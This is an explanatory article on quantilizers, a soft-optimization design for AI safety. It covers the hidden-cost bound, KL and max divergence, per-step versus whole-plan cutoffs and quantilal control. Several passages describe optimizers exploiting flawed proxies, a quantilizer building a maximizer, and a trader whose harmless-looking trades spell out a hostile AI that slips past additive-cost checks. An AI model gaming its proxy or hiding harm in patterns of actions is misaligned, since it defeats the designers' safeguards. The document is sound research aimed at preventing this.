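# Quantilizing Single Actions and Quantilizing Whole Plans: Compounding, KL Penalties and Dynamic Consistency

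## What a quantilizer is and what it guarantees

A quantilizer is an artificial agent designed to pursue a goal without pursuing it as hard as it can. An ordinary maximizer takes the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of behaviour, typically a model of what a person would do, and picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent of what that source would produce. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. The theory is short for a single decision but gets harder when the agent acts many times, because choosing each action this way differs from choosing a whole plan this way.

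### Why not take the best option

Designers can rarely write down a score that covers everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's article, gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Such a score is usually called a proxy. The agent's proxy utility is the number it uses, which may differ from what its designers want.

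Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose the agent chooses among N equally good options, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error. The option that looks best is then the one with the largest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate for that option as the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This grows with the number of options, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 3.2 for a thousand.

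With errors this mild, the winner may disappoint but is usually decent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone. The result can be much worse when large errors are more common than large successes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error and varies the error's distribution. If extreme errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values. Past that point, selecting harder on the measure gives worse results.

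*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar small example. A language model can give three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model looks informative on ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But a maximizer always returns the third answer, which is the worst of the three and which the language model alone would give only 2% of the time.

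### The sampling rule

A quantilizer needs two things besides its proxy utility. One is the base distribution, which gives each action $a$ the probability $b(a)$ that the trusted source would take it. The other is the cutoff $q$, a number above 0 and at most 1. The agent ranks the actions by proxy utility and goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a total base probability of $q$. It then samples from those actions in proportion to their base probabilities, so its own probabilities $p(a)$ are

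$$p(a)=\begin{cases} b(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the threshold action,}\\ \text{the probability left over} & \text{if } a \text{ is the threshold action,}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.}\end{cases}$$

With $q=1$ this is pure imitation of the base. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes maximization, though only over things the base might do.

Suppose an office wants software to book its staff's trips. The clerk who does the job now would choose each of ten itineraries with probability 0.1, and these save 10, 20, 30, up to 100 euros against the standard fare. The saving is the proxy utility. At $q=0.2$ the software picks the itineraries that save 90 and 100 euros with probability 0.5 each. At $q=0.25$ the cutoff falls within the third-best itinerary, so the top two get probability $0.1/0.25=0.4$ each and the third, which saves 80 euros, gets the remaining 0.2.

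Now suppose the cheapest itinerary has a connection so tight that it costs the office an average of 60 euros in missed meetings, and nobody thought to include this in the score. The averages, in euros, are as follows.

| Cutoff q | Saving | Hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 55 | 6 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 12 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 30 | 65 |
| 0.1 (here, maximization) | 100 | 60 | 40 |

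Moderate cutoffs beat both the clerk and the maximizer here, but this depends on the numbers. If the tight connection costs 500 euros instead of 60, the clerk nets 5 euros and every lower cutoff does worse. In the three-answer example, a cutoff of 0.5 produces the bad answer 4% of the time and the best one 96% of the time. The average quality is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the unaided language model and 0.4 for the maximizer.

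An approximate quantilizer is not especially hard to build today. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training a policy that you think is safe, such as a language model that imitates people, sampling from it to estimate the score at the chosen percentile, and then sampling until an action beats that score. Another reader worries that a clever agent could pad the list with thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. This would not help the agent, because the cutoff depends on the base probability of the options rather than their number, and variants that the base would almost never produce have very little probability even in total.

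### The bound on hidden cost

Let $c(a)$ be any cost that the proxy utility leaves out. Nobody has to know what it is, only that it is never negative. The proof needs one more term, the density ratio $p(a)/b(a)$, which is how many times more likely the agent makes an outcome than the base does. The sampling rule keeps this ratio at or below $1/q$ for every action, since the threshold action gets at most its full share. Hence

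$$\mathbb{E}_p[c]=\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a)$$

$$=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

The expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base, so at most ten times for a cutoff of 0.1 and a hundred times for 0.01. The booking table shows the worst case, where all of the hidden cost is on the top-ranked action, so the bound holds with equality in every row. *Embedded Agency* suggests that designers can use the bound to set the cutoff. If the clerk's average hidden cost is 6 euros and the office will accept an average of 30, then $q=6/30=0.2$.

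Taylor also proved a converse. Among all rules that meet this bound for every non-negative cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. If a cost function is 1 on an action $a$ and 0 everywhere else, its expected cost is $p(a)$ under the rule and $b(a)$ under the base, so any rule that meets the bound has $p(a)\le b(a)/q$. This caps the probability of every action. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility under these caps by filling the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the total probability reaches 1.

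A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this converse a more important part of the work than the general advice to stay near a safe policy, and that seems right. Many methods stay near a safe policy in some sense, but the theorem identifies which sense of "near" is right for a designer who trusts the base and knows only the sign of the hidden cost.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) recasts the result as a game. The designer picks a rule, and an adversary then picks any hidden cost that averages at most $k$ under the base. A quantilizer is guaranteed its expected proxy utility minus $k/q$. With $k=6$, the "Net" column of the table shows this guaranteed value, and no rule can guarantee the office more than 70 euros. Methods that add an imitation score to an optimization score do badly in this game if they choose a single action.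 They put all their probability on that action, so its density ratio is $1/b(a)$, which grows without limit as the options get finer.

### Two measures of distance from the base

Two standard quantities summarize the density ratios of a whole distribution. The max divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of the ratio under the agent's own behaviour:

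$$D_{\max}=\ln\max_a\frac{p(a)}{b(a)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{b(a)}.$$

Suppose the base takes each of four actions with probability 0.25, and the agent takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The ratios of the agent's probabilities to the base's are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the max divergence is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The KL divergence is $0.5\ln 2+0.25\ln 0.5\approx 0.17$.

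KL and max divergence are both Rényi divergences, of order 1 and infinite order respectively. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the divergence never falls as the order rises, so a limit on max divergence is also a limit on KL. The paper also works out the case of conditioning a distribution on a subset, which is what a quantilizer does when its cutoff falls exactly between two actions. The divergence is then $\ln(1/q)$ at every order, or about 1.61 for $q=0.2$.

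A limit on KL divergence does not usefully limit max divergence. Suppose the base causes some disaster with probability 0.0001 and the agent causes it with probability 0.01, while all other outcomes keep their relative frequencies. The disaster is 100 times more likely under the agent, so the max divergence is 4.6. The KL divergence is only 0.036, less than in the harmless four-action example, because KL is an average over the agent's behaviour and a rare event contributes little to it, even when that event matters most.

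The choice between the two measures changes what the agent does. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty proportional to its divergence from the base. If the penalty uses max divergence, the best policy is a quantilizer whose cutoff depends on the size of the penalty. If it uses KL, the best policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{u(a)/\lambda}$ and rescales, where $u$ is the proxy utility and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. In the booking example with $\lambda=10$ euros, each itinerary becomes 2.7 times as likely as the one ranked just below it. The cheapest is chosen 63% of the time, a density ratio of 6.3, and every other itinerary remains possible.

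A common shortcut is to draw $n$ samples from the base and keep the one with the highest score. An option can be returned only if it is among the $n$ draws, so no density ratio exceeds $n$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence. With ten samples, density ratios are capped at 10, as they are for a quantilizer with a cutoff of 0.1, but the KL divergence is at most 1.40, compared with the quantilizer's 2.30.

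### Where the guarantee stops

The bound is relative to the base, so the base has to be safer than the level of risk we would accept from the quantilizer. If the base causes a disaster once in ten thousand decisions, a quantilizer with a cutoff of 0.01 may cause one in a hundred. *Embedded Agency* raises the practical questions of where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their average error. Lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance, possibly until the quantilizer suddenly fails.

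The cap also limits how likely the quantilizer is to take good actions. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that imitates a person filling in a Sudoku, but too poorly to solve the puzzle. If the imitation succeeds once in a million tries, a quantilizer built on it needs a cutoff of two in a million to succeed half the time. At that cutoff, its expected cost is only bounded at 500,000 times the imitation's.

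The guarantee requires that hidden cost is never negative, because unnoticed benefits can mask unnoticed harm in the clerk's average. Suppose nine of the clerk's ten itineraries each bring an unnoticed benefit worth 10 euros, and the tenth does unnoticed harm worth 90. These effects average out to zero, so the clerk looks harmless. If the harmful itinerary ranks first, a quantilizer with a cutoff of 0.1 picks it every time and loses 90 euros, because the cutoff has removed the benefits that offset the harm. Carey proves that when hidden benefits can reach $m$ per action, the guarantee drops by a further $m(1-q)/q$, which is 90 here.

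If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harm is limited, either imitation or outright maximization offers a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between, because one enormous benefit on an action the quantilizer never takes can offset harm on every action it does take. If both are unlimited, only imitation keeps a guarantee. Among the weaknesses Taylor found, MIRI also lists base distributions whose ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

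Sources differ on whether a quantilizer would remain one. An agent content with any good-enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* warns that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The two positions are compatible because MIRI's reply depends on the base distribution. A base that imitates software engineers, who routinely write optimizers, would make delegation quite ordinary.

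### Actions, plans and trajectories

The theorems apply to any set of options with a base distribution over it and a score. An action is a single choice, such as booking the 9:40 train. A plan specifies what to do after every possible history, such as booking the 9:40, taking the bus if the train is full, and asking for a refund if the traveller cancels. A trajectory is one sequence of actions and events that occurs, such as the train being full and the software booking the bus.

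To apply the theory to tasks with many steps, Carey treats each option as a complete policy, or plan, and measures proxy utility and hidden effects over a whole episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the agent instead chooses at random among states with high observed reward. The two-line proof works for any of these objects, as long as the hidden cost is a function of the same object. A bound for single bookings therefore covers the harm one booking does by itself, but harm that arises only from a combination of bookings needs a bound on the combination.

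## How cutting off each action differs from cutting off whole plans

Software that books a team's travel takes many actions, so its designer has to choose whether to apply a fixed cutoff $q$ to each action separately (a per-step quantilizer) or to complete sequences of actions (a whole-trajectory quantilizer). The same value of $q$ has very different effects in the two cases.

At a cutoff of 0.2, the booking software picks the itinerary with the tight connection half the time, while the clerk picks it one time in ten. Suppose five colleagues are travelling to a pitch worth 100,000 euros, and the office loses the business only if all five take that itinerary. If the clerk books each traveller independently, this happens one time in 100,000, for an expected loss of 1 euro. If the software quantilizes each booking separately, it happens one time in 32, for an expected loss of 3,125 euros. Each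 tight connection is five times as likely as under the clerk, so all five together are $5^5=3{,}125$ times as likely. If the software applied the same cutoff to complete sets of five bookings, the expected loss would be at most 5 euros.

### Two games

Taylor worked out the simplest case in a September 2015 post, the first entry in LessWrong's *Quantilization* index. An agent plays two unrelated games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. Under the base distribution, both numbers are chosen uniformly at random, so the average total is 1. The cutoff is 1/8. Only the agent's choices affect what happens, so a plan and a trajectory are both pairs of numbers.

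The possible pairs $(x,y)$ fill a square with sides of length 1. A quantilizer over pairs keeps the eighth of the square where the sum is highest, which is the corner triangle where $x+y\ge 1.5$, with two short sides of length 0.5. Every pair in it is 8 times as likely as under the base. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names numbers between 0.875 and 1, so its pairs fill a square with an area of 1/64, and each is 64 times as likely as under the base.

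If a hidden cost arises only when both numbers are at least 0.875, separate cutoffs multiply its expected value by 64. A single cutoff on the pair multiplies it by 8, which the usual $1/q$ bound allows.

Separate cutoffs score higher, with an average total of 1.875 against 5/3 (about 1.667) for the triangle. But their density ratio is 64, compared with 8 for the triangle. Any quantilizer scores higher if it is allowed to move further from the base, so a fair comparison must hold the ratio fixed.

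| Largest density ratio for a pair | Average total, one cutoff on the pair | Average total, separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.667 (cutoff 1/8) | 1.646 (cutoff 0.354 in each game) |
| 64 | 1.882 (cutoff 1/64) | 1.875 (cutoff 1/8 in each game) |

These numbers come from two formulas. With a cutoff of $q\le 1/2$ on the pair, the triangle's short sides have length $\sqrt{2q}$ and the average total is $2-\tfrac23\sqrt{2q}$. Separate cutoffs with the same overall ratio are $\sqrt q$ in each game, and their average total is $2-\sqrt q$. The shortfall from a perfect score of 2 is always about 6% smaller with one cutoff on the pair.

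At equal ratios, the joint cutoff must achieve at least as much proxy utility as a pair of separate cutoffs. This follows from Taylor's converse theorem, since separate cutoffs are another rule for choosing pairs and can at best match the quantilizer over pairs. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) describes the theorem as a frontier on which quantilizers, as the cap on the ratio varies, give the best available combinations of proxy utility and guaranteed limit on hidden cost.

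Separate cutoffs lose value because they apply to each number alone, not to the total. At a ratio of 8, they allow any pair in which both numbers are at least 0.646. That includes (0.65, 0.65), which totals only 1.3, and excludes (0.6, 0.95), which totals 1.55. About 17% of the pairs they allow are outside the triangle of pairs that the joint cutoff allows, and the average total of these is 1.43. The joint cutoff replaces them with pairs that have one lower number and one very high one, whose average total is 1.55.

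### Many steps

With $T$ independent steps, the density ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$\frac{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{b(a_1,\dots,a_T)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(a_t)}{b(a_t)}\;\le\; q^{-T}.$$

The right-hand side grows very quickly unless the cutoff is close to 1.

| Cutoff at each step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 billion | $10^{100}$ |
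| 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

These figures are upper bounds, because a step can contribute a full factor of $1/q$ only if the base spreads its probability over enough options. If the base takes some action 95% of the time, a quantilizer cannot make that action more than about 1.05 times as likely, whatever the cutoff, so routine steps add little to the overall factor.

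Where the ratio reaches this ceiling, the guarantee soon becomes worthless as steps are added. Twenty steps at a cutoff of 0.5 give a ratio of about a million. If the base produces some disastrous sequence once in a million attempts, the agent could produce it every time without violating the bound.

A designer can avoid this by fixing the total cutoff first and setting the cutoff for each of the $T$ steps to the total's $T$-th root. For a total of 0.01 over 100 steps, each step's cutoff is about 0.955, so at each step the agent discards the worst 4.5% of what the base would do and otherwise imitates it.

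That is safe, but it makes poor use of the total. Suppose the agent plays Taylor's number-naming game $T$ times instead of twice, and the largest ratio for the whole sequence is 100. The next table gives the average gain over the base, which averages $T/2$ in total. The last column uses a normal approximation for 100 and 1,000 games, and a slightly corrected version for ten.

| Games | Cutoff in each game | Gain with separate cutoffs | Gain with one cutoff of 0.01 on the whole sequence |
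|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 1.85 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 2.25 | 7.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 2.30 | 24.3 |

The two approaches give almost the same total gain over two games, but over a thousand games a single cutoff on the whole sequence gains ten times as much as separate cutoffs. The gain from separate cutoffs never exceeds $\tfrac12\ln 100\approx 2.30$, however many games there are, while the gain from a single cutoff grows with the square root of the number of games.

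Both agents in the 100-game row sample from 1% of the base's sequences, but each keeps a different 1%. Separate cutoffs keep the sequences in which every number is above 0.045. They exclude a sequence with a single 0.03, even if the other 99 numbers are excellent, but allow a sequence of a hundred 0.05s. The whole-trajectory quantilizer keeps the sequences with the highest totals.

MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and neither version is fully satisfactory there. A per-step quantilizer with a low cutoff loses its guarantee for whole sequences. A whole-trajectory quantilizer keeps the guarantee, but its average per game falls to 0.577 at 100 games and 0.524 at 1,000, compared with 0.5 for the base. An agent that makes thousands of decisions under one cutoff therefore comes close to imitating the base in each one.

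Quantilizing whole plans is also harder to do in practice. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, calls sampling an entire action sequence at once impractical because an agent has to react to its environment. Gillen suggests working out the desired distribution over plans, then sampling each action conditional on the previous ones. According to the post, this will look like quantilizing each action separately when the actions affect the cost independently, and like quantilizing pairs of actions when they interact.

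The first half of that does not hold for an ordinary quantilizer over pairs. Taylor's two games are unrelated, yet the triangle makes the second number depend on the first. Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, makes the related point that such an agent cannot forget its past rewards.

A commenter on Gillen's post raises the older worry that individually likely actions can add up to an unlikely plan, and doubts that many problems split exactly into separate parts. One reply is that approximate splits may be good enough. If not, the agent can generate candidates from an approximate distribution and reject some to correct the proportions. The correct density is easy to compute for any candidate, since it is the base probability divided by $q$. But nobody in the exchange worked out how much an approximate split would change the effective cutoff.

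### Selection in bits

Bits are a convenient unit for measuring selection, with each bit halving the fraction of the base distribution that the quantilizer keeps. A cutoff of 1/2 applies one bit, and a cutoff of 1/8 applies three. In general, a quantilizer with cutoff $q$ applies $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, which is its max divergence with the logarithm taken to base 2.

Gillen connects this quantity to Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of optimization power, which is the number of times an agent can halve the search space, and to Vanessa Kosoy's intelligence measure, which depends on the share of random policies that would do better than the agent's. If the random policies come from the base distribution, Kosoy's measure for a quantilizer equals $-\log q$. A cutoff of 0.001 then gives about ten bits. Gillen's rough intuition is that a quantilizer with this cutoff, built on human actions, would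 be about as intelligent as one person in a thousand, though he warns against trusting this very far.

In 2021, the LessWrong user Itaibn0 gave the bits a more concrete meaning, claiming that a quantilizer with a cutoff of $2^{-n}$ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only $n$ bits. More precisely, the claim is that each can match the other if given a number of extra bits that does not grow with $n$.

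Suppose a perfect optimizer's strategy can be described in $n$ bits. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, it gives this strategy a probability of at least roughly $2^{-n}$. A quantilizer that samples only from the top share of that size therefore can't return a strategy worse than the optimizer's.

An optimizer with slightly more than $n$ bits of output can get a strategy from the top $2^{-n}$ of the ranking, where the quantilizer draws its strategies. A pseudo-random generator, which is a short program, can produce a long list of strategies drawn from the base. About one in every $2^n$ entries is in the top $2^{-n}$, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of $2^n$ entries. Its position takes about $n$ bits to write down, so the optimizer can send that position and get the strategy.

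Itaibn0 took this as a reason to regard quantilizers as a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had not been satisfied. Someone pointed out in reply that a quantilizer's performance depends on its base distribution. Suppose people steer a humanoid robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer built on an imitation of them, with a cutoff of 0.25, does better. It is equivalent to a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which are used as the random seed for the imitated person.

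The reply seems right for a single decision. Two bits of selection among things people would do with a joystick are much less worrying than two bits of selection among arbitrary programs. But bits add up, so over $T$ independent steps a per-step quantilizer with cutoff $q$ applies $T\log_2(1/q)$ bits. At a cutoff of 0.25, a hundred decisions give the superintelligence 200 bits with which to influence the imitated person, while a whole-trajectory quantilizer with the same cutoff gives it two bits for the entire sequence.

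### How a choice is divided

The number of steps in a decision is often arbitrary. Suppose an agent has to pick one of 64 options, the base distribution gives each option equal probability, and the cutoff is 1/2. If the agent chooses once from the full list, it samples from the top 32.

Suppose the agent instead reaches the same options through six yes/no questions, each of which halves the remaining list. The base distribution gives each answer probability 1/2, so every option still has a base probability of 1/64. But at each question, one answer makes up the whole top half of the base distribution, so a cutoff of 1/2 makes the agent give that answer every time.

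The result depends on how the agent values an answer. If it values each answer by what it will do next, it takes the better of the last two options at the sixth question. At the fifth, it accounts for that later choice and takes the pair containing the best of the remaining four, and so on back to the first question. It therefore ends with the best of the 64 options, as an ordinary maximizer would. If it instead values each answer by what the base would do next, it still ends with a single option, but perhaps not the best one.

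Other divisions fall in between.

| Questions | Possible answers to each | Options the agent might pick | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 64 |

The base, the options and the cutoff are the same in every row. How hard an agent optimizes under a per-step cutoff therefore also depends on how many steps it takes and how open each step is. Both could be accidents of the interface. Booking software might choose a complete itinerary, or it might choose the train, the seat and the hotel in turn. An agent that can break its work into smaller decisions, each with its own cutoff, would also optimize harder by doing so.

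If a designer knows there will be six questions, they can raise the cutoff for each to 0.891, the sixth root of 0.5, so that no option has more than twice its base probability. But every option then remains possible, including the worst. A whole-trajectory quantilizer ranks complete results instead. With a total cutoff of 1/2, it samples from the top 32 of the 64 options regardless of the number of questions, just as an agent choosing once from the full list would.

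### When hidden costs add up

Taylor gives a good defence of per-step cutoffs in the same post as the two-game example. Many hidden costs do not depend on combinations of actions. If each tight connection costs the office 60 euros in missed meetings, regardless of who else is travelling, the cost of a year's bookings is the sum of the costs of the individual bookings.

Suppose the games are independent and the total hidden cost is a sum of non-negative costs $c_t$, one for each game. Expectations of sums are sums of expectations, so the single-decision bound applies to each term:

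$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\sum_t c_t(a_t)\right]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_p[c_t(a_t)]$$

$$\le\frac1q\sum_t\mathbb{E}_b[c_t(a_t)].$$

The total expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base's, however many games there are. The factor $q^{-T}$ doesn't appear because no term depends on more than one action. If the clerk makes 250 bookings a year, tight connections cost the office 1,500 euros on average. Software that quantilizes each booking at 0.2 raises this to 7,500 euros, five times as much, just as it does for one booking.

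This makes per-step cutoffs look much better. Over a hundred rounds of the number-naming game, an agent with a cutoff of 0.01 in each round averages 99.5 out of 100 points per round, while an agent with a single cutoff of 0.01 on the whole sequence averages 57.7. If costs are additive, both agents keep their expected cost within 100 times the base's.

The comparison is again slightly unfair, this time to the whole-trajectory quantilizer, which stays well inside that limit. Its cutoff applies to the total, so it changes each round very little. No number in any one round is more than about 1.5 times as likely as under the base, and additive costs cannot rise by more than that factor either. Separate cutoffs still do better under this stricter limit. A cutoff of 0.66 in each round also keeps additive costs to about 1.5 times the base's, and it averages 67 points.

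The comparison reverses in the same way in the two-game example. The triangle makes a number close to 1 about four times as likely in either game, so costs that add across the games can rise fourfold. Separate cutoffs of 1/4 have the same fourfold limit but score 1.75, compared with 1.667 for the triangle.

The choice between the two quantilizers depends on which hidden costs the designer wants to guard against. If the costs may depend on any combination of actions, one cutoff on the whole sequence gives the best score for a given guarantee. If the costs are additive, the guarantee only limits how likely each action is in its own game, and quantilizing each game separately gives the best score within that limit. The additive argument requires the games to be independent, though. If early actions affect the situation in which later ones happen, the designer has to make a different assumption,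 such as a cost that is additive over the states the agent visits.

### A million harmless trades

Taylor considers the additive assumption potentially dangerous and gives an example in which almost all of the harm comes from a pattern of actions. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice probability 1/2. Another computer watches the trades and writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale. After a million trades, it runs the file as a program.

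Now suppose the AI sells only in the minutes that correspond to the 1s in the source code of a hostile AI. Each trade is ordinary, and the base would have made it half the time, but the million trades together launch the hostile AI. If its code takes up 100,000 bits, the base would write it with a probability of about $10^{-30{,}000}$, while this trader writes it for certain. Anyone who assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each trade will wrongly conclude that this trader is at most twice as harmful as the base.

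The story is about the safety criterion, since an additive cost bound would approve the hostile trader. The trader is not a quantilizer. Taylor says that independent quantilization would not lead to this outcome, and her intuition is that it is usually not dangerous.

There are good grounds for that intuition. An agent that quantilizes each trade by that minute's profit follows the share price, and there is no reason to expect the share price to spell out a program. A large density ratio is also harmless if the base probability is small enough. With a cutoff of 0.9 and two actions that are equally likely under the base distribution, the better one gets a probability of 0.556. Over a thousand trades, the largest density ratio is then about $10^{46}$, but any particular pattern of trades still has a probability of at most about $10^{-255}$.

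The intuition is less reassuring when the agent looks ahead. Suppose its score is the final balance of the trading account, and some million-bit program would inflate that balance by breaking into the exchange. If the agent values each trade according to how it will act in the remaining minutes, it is in the same position as with the six yes/no questions, but with a million of them. With a cutoff of 1/2 on each answer, it always gives the better one, so it writes whichever file leads to the highest balance. A single cutoff of 1/2 on the whole sequence would let it make any given file at most twice as likely as under the base.

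Independent quantilization is therefore much safer for an agent that scores each decision on its own than for one that plans ahead, even with the same cutoff and base. But scoring decisions separately does not always prevent harm. In the five-colleague example, the itinerary that scores best for each traveller is also the one that does the damage in combination. This kind of harm can occur without planning if the same mistake scores well at every step.

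Taylor left open whether some condition on hidden costs could allow independent quantilization, or something like it, and still rule out the trader that writes the hostile program. The condition would have to be stronger than a bound on additive costs alone but weaker than a bound on every possible cost of a sequence, which makes the agent almost an imitator in long tasks.

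## Limiting how often each state is visited

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy proposed quantilal control as one answer to Taylor's open question. It limits how much more often the agent visits each state than the base policy does, rather than limiting single actions or whole trajectories.

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of control over time. It has a finite list of states and a finite list of actions, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, however the agent got there. Each state $s$ pays a proxy reward $R(s)$. Rewards count for less the later they come, so that a reward $n$ days away has $\gamma^n$ times the weight of one today, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The discounted frequency with which a policy $\pi$ visits a state is

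$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma^n\,\Pr(\text{the state on day } n \text{ is } s).$$

These frequencies add up to 1. If the task had a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after each day, $d_\pi(s)$ would be the probability that the agent is in $s$ on the last day.

Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty $c(s)\ge 0$ on each state, summed over time with the same discounting. This extends the additive costs of independent games to tasks where one action changes the situation for the next. The expected hidden cost is then $\sum_s d_\pi(s)c(s)$, and the proof for single decisions also works with visit frequencies in place of probabilities. If the agent visits no state more than twice as often as the base policy, its expected hidden cost is at most twice the base policy's.

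### The objective as a game

Suppose the designer believes that the hidden cost averages at most $\eta$ under the base policy, whose visit frequencies are $d_b(s)$. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary then places the penalty wherever it hurts most, subject to that average. As Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, explains, the adversary need only consider penalizing one state at a time. A penalty of $\eta/d_b(s)$ on state $s$ alone costs the base policy exactly $\eta$ and costs the agent $\eta\,d_\pi(s)/d_b(s)$. The adversary picks the state where this ratio is largest, so the agent should maximize

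$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)}.$$

If the base policy never visits some state, a penalty there does not increase the base policy's expected penalty. The adversary can therefore make it arbitrarily large, so the agent has to avoid that state completely.

This is Carey's game with visit frequencies in place of action probabilities. If an agent could divide its time freely among the states, it would solve the game by quantilizing over states. But a real agent has to start in some state and can only move as the transitions allow.

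*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an example in which one state has a falsely high reward and there are many ways to reach and leave it. Picking at random among high-reward policies gives little protection, because most of them collect their reward from that state. A state's visit frequency adds up visits by every route, so limiting it restrains all of these policies, provided the base policy rarely visits the state.

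### A machine with three speeds

Suppose a factory lets software set a machine's speed each day. A slow day earns nothing, a normal day earns 60 euros and a fast day earns 100. The base policy is that of the human operator, who runs the machine slow with probability 0.5, normal with 0.4 and fast with 0.1, regardless of the previous day's speed. The first day is always slow, and $\gamma=0.9$.

The first day has weight 0.1 and all later days together have weight 0.9. The operator's visit frequencies are therefore $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$ for slow, 0.36 for normal and 0.09 for fast. Let $\eta$ be 5 euros.

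To find the best policy, suppose the agent may visit each state at most $M$ times as often as the operator. As $M$ rises from 1 to 2, the agent replaces slow days with normal and fast ones. Each unit of $M$ raises the frequency of fast days by 0.09 and of normal days by 0.36, which earns $9+21.6=30.6$ euros and costs 5. At $M=2$ no slow days remain except the first. Beyond that, the agent can only replace normal days with fast ones, which earns $0.09\times40=3.6$ euros per unit of $M$ and still costs 5, so the agent stops at 2. It then chooses fast on 20% of days after the first and normal on 80%, which gives frequencies of 0.18 and 0.72.

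| Rule after the first day | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the operator | 30.6 | 1 | 25.6 |
| Always normal | 54.0 | 2.5 | 41.5 |
| Alternate normal and fast | 71.1 | 4.7 | 47.4 |
| Normal 80%, fast 20% | 61.2 | 2 | 51.2 |
| Always fast | 90.0 | 10 | 40.0 |

A per-step quantilizer with a cutoff of 0.5 would also run the machine fast on 20% of later days and normal on 80%. The two methods agree here because the operator behaves the same way every day and any speed can follow any other. They give different results when small changes in action build up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of software that doses insulin and has an incentive to reduce insulin costs. Each dose is only slightly smaller than the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves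 that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

### Why the best policy needs no memory

The objective depends on a policy only through its visit frequencies, which makes the problem much easier than choosing among whole trajectories. Any policy that uses its full history can be replaced by one that uses only the date and the current state. On each day and in each state, the new policy follows the average of what the old one would do over all the histories that lead there. The two policies have the same probability of being in each state on the first day, hence on the second, and so on, so they have the same visit frequencies and the same guaranteed value.

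With geometric discounting, the agent does not need to know the date either. Each day has $\gamma$ times the weight of the day before, so the visit frequencies satisfy a single balance equation that does not depend on the date. The equation still holds if the agent averages its choices in each state over all dates, weighting each date by its contribution to that state's frequency.

In ordinary control, at least one optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state. A quantilal agent generally has to randomize, since a fixed action may put too much weight on one state. The best fixed rule for the machine alternates normal and fast days and guarantees 47.4 euros, while the randomized rule guarantees 51.2. In this example, the agent could replace randomization with a schedule of fast days whose discounted weights add up to 0.18.

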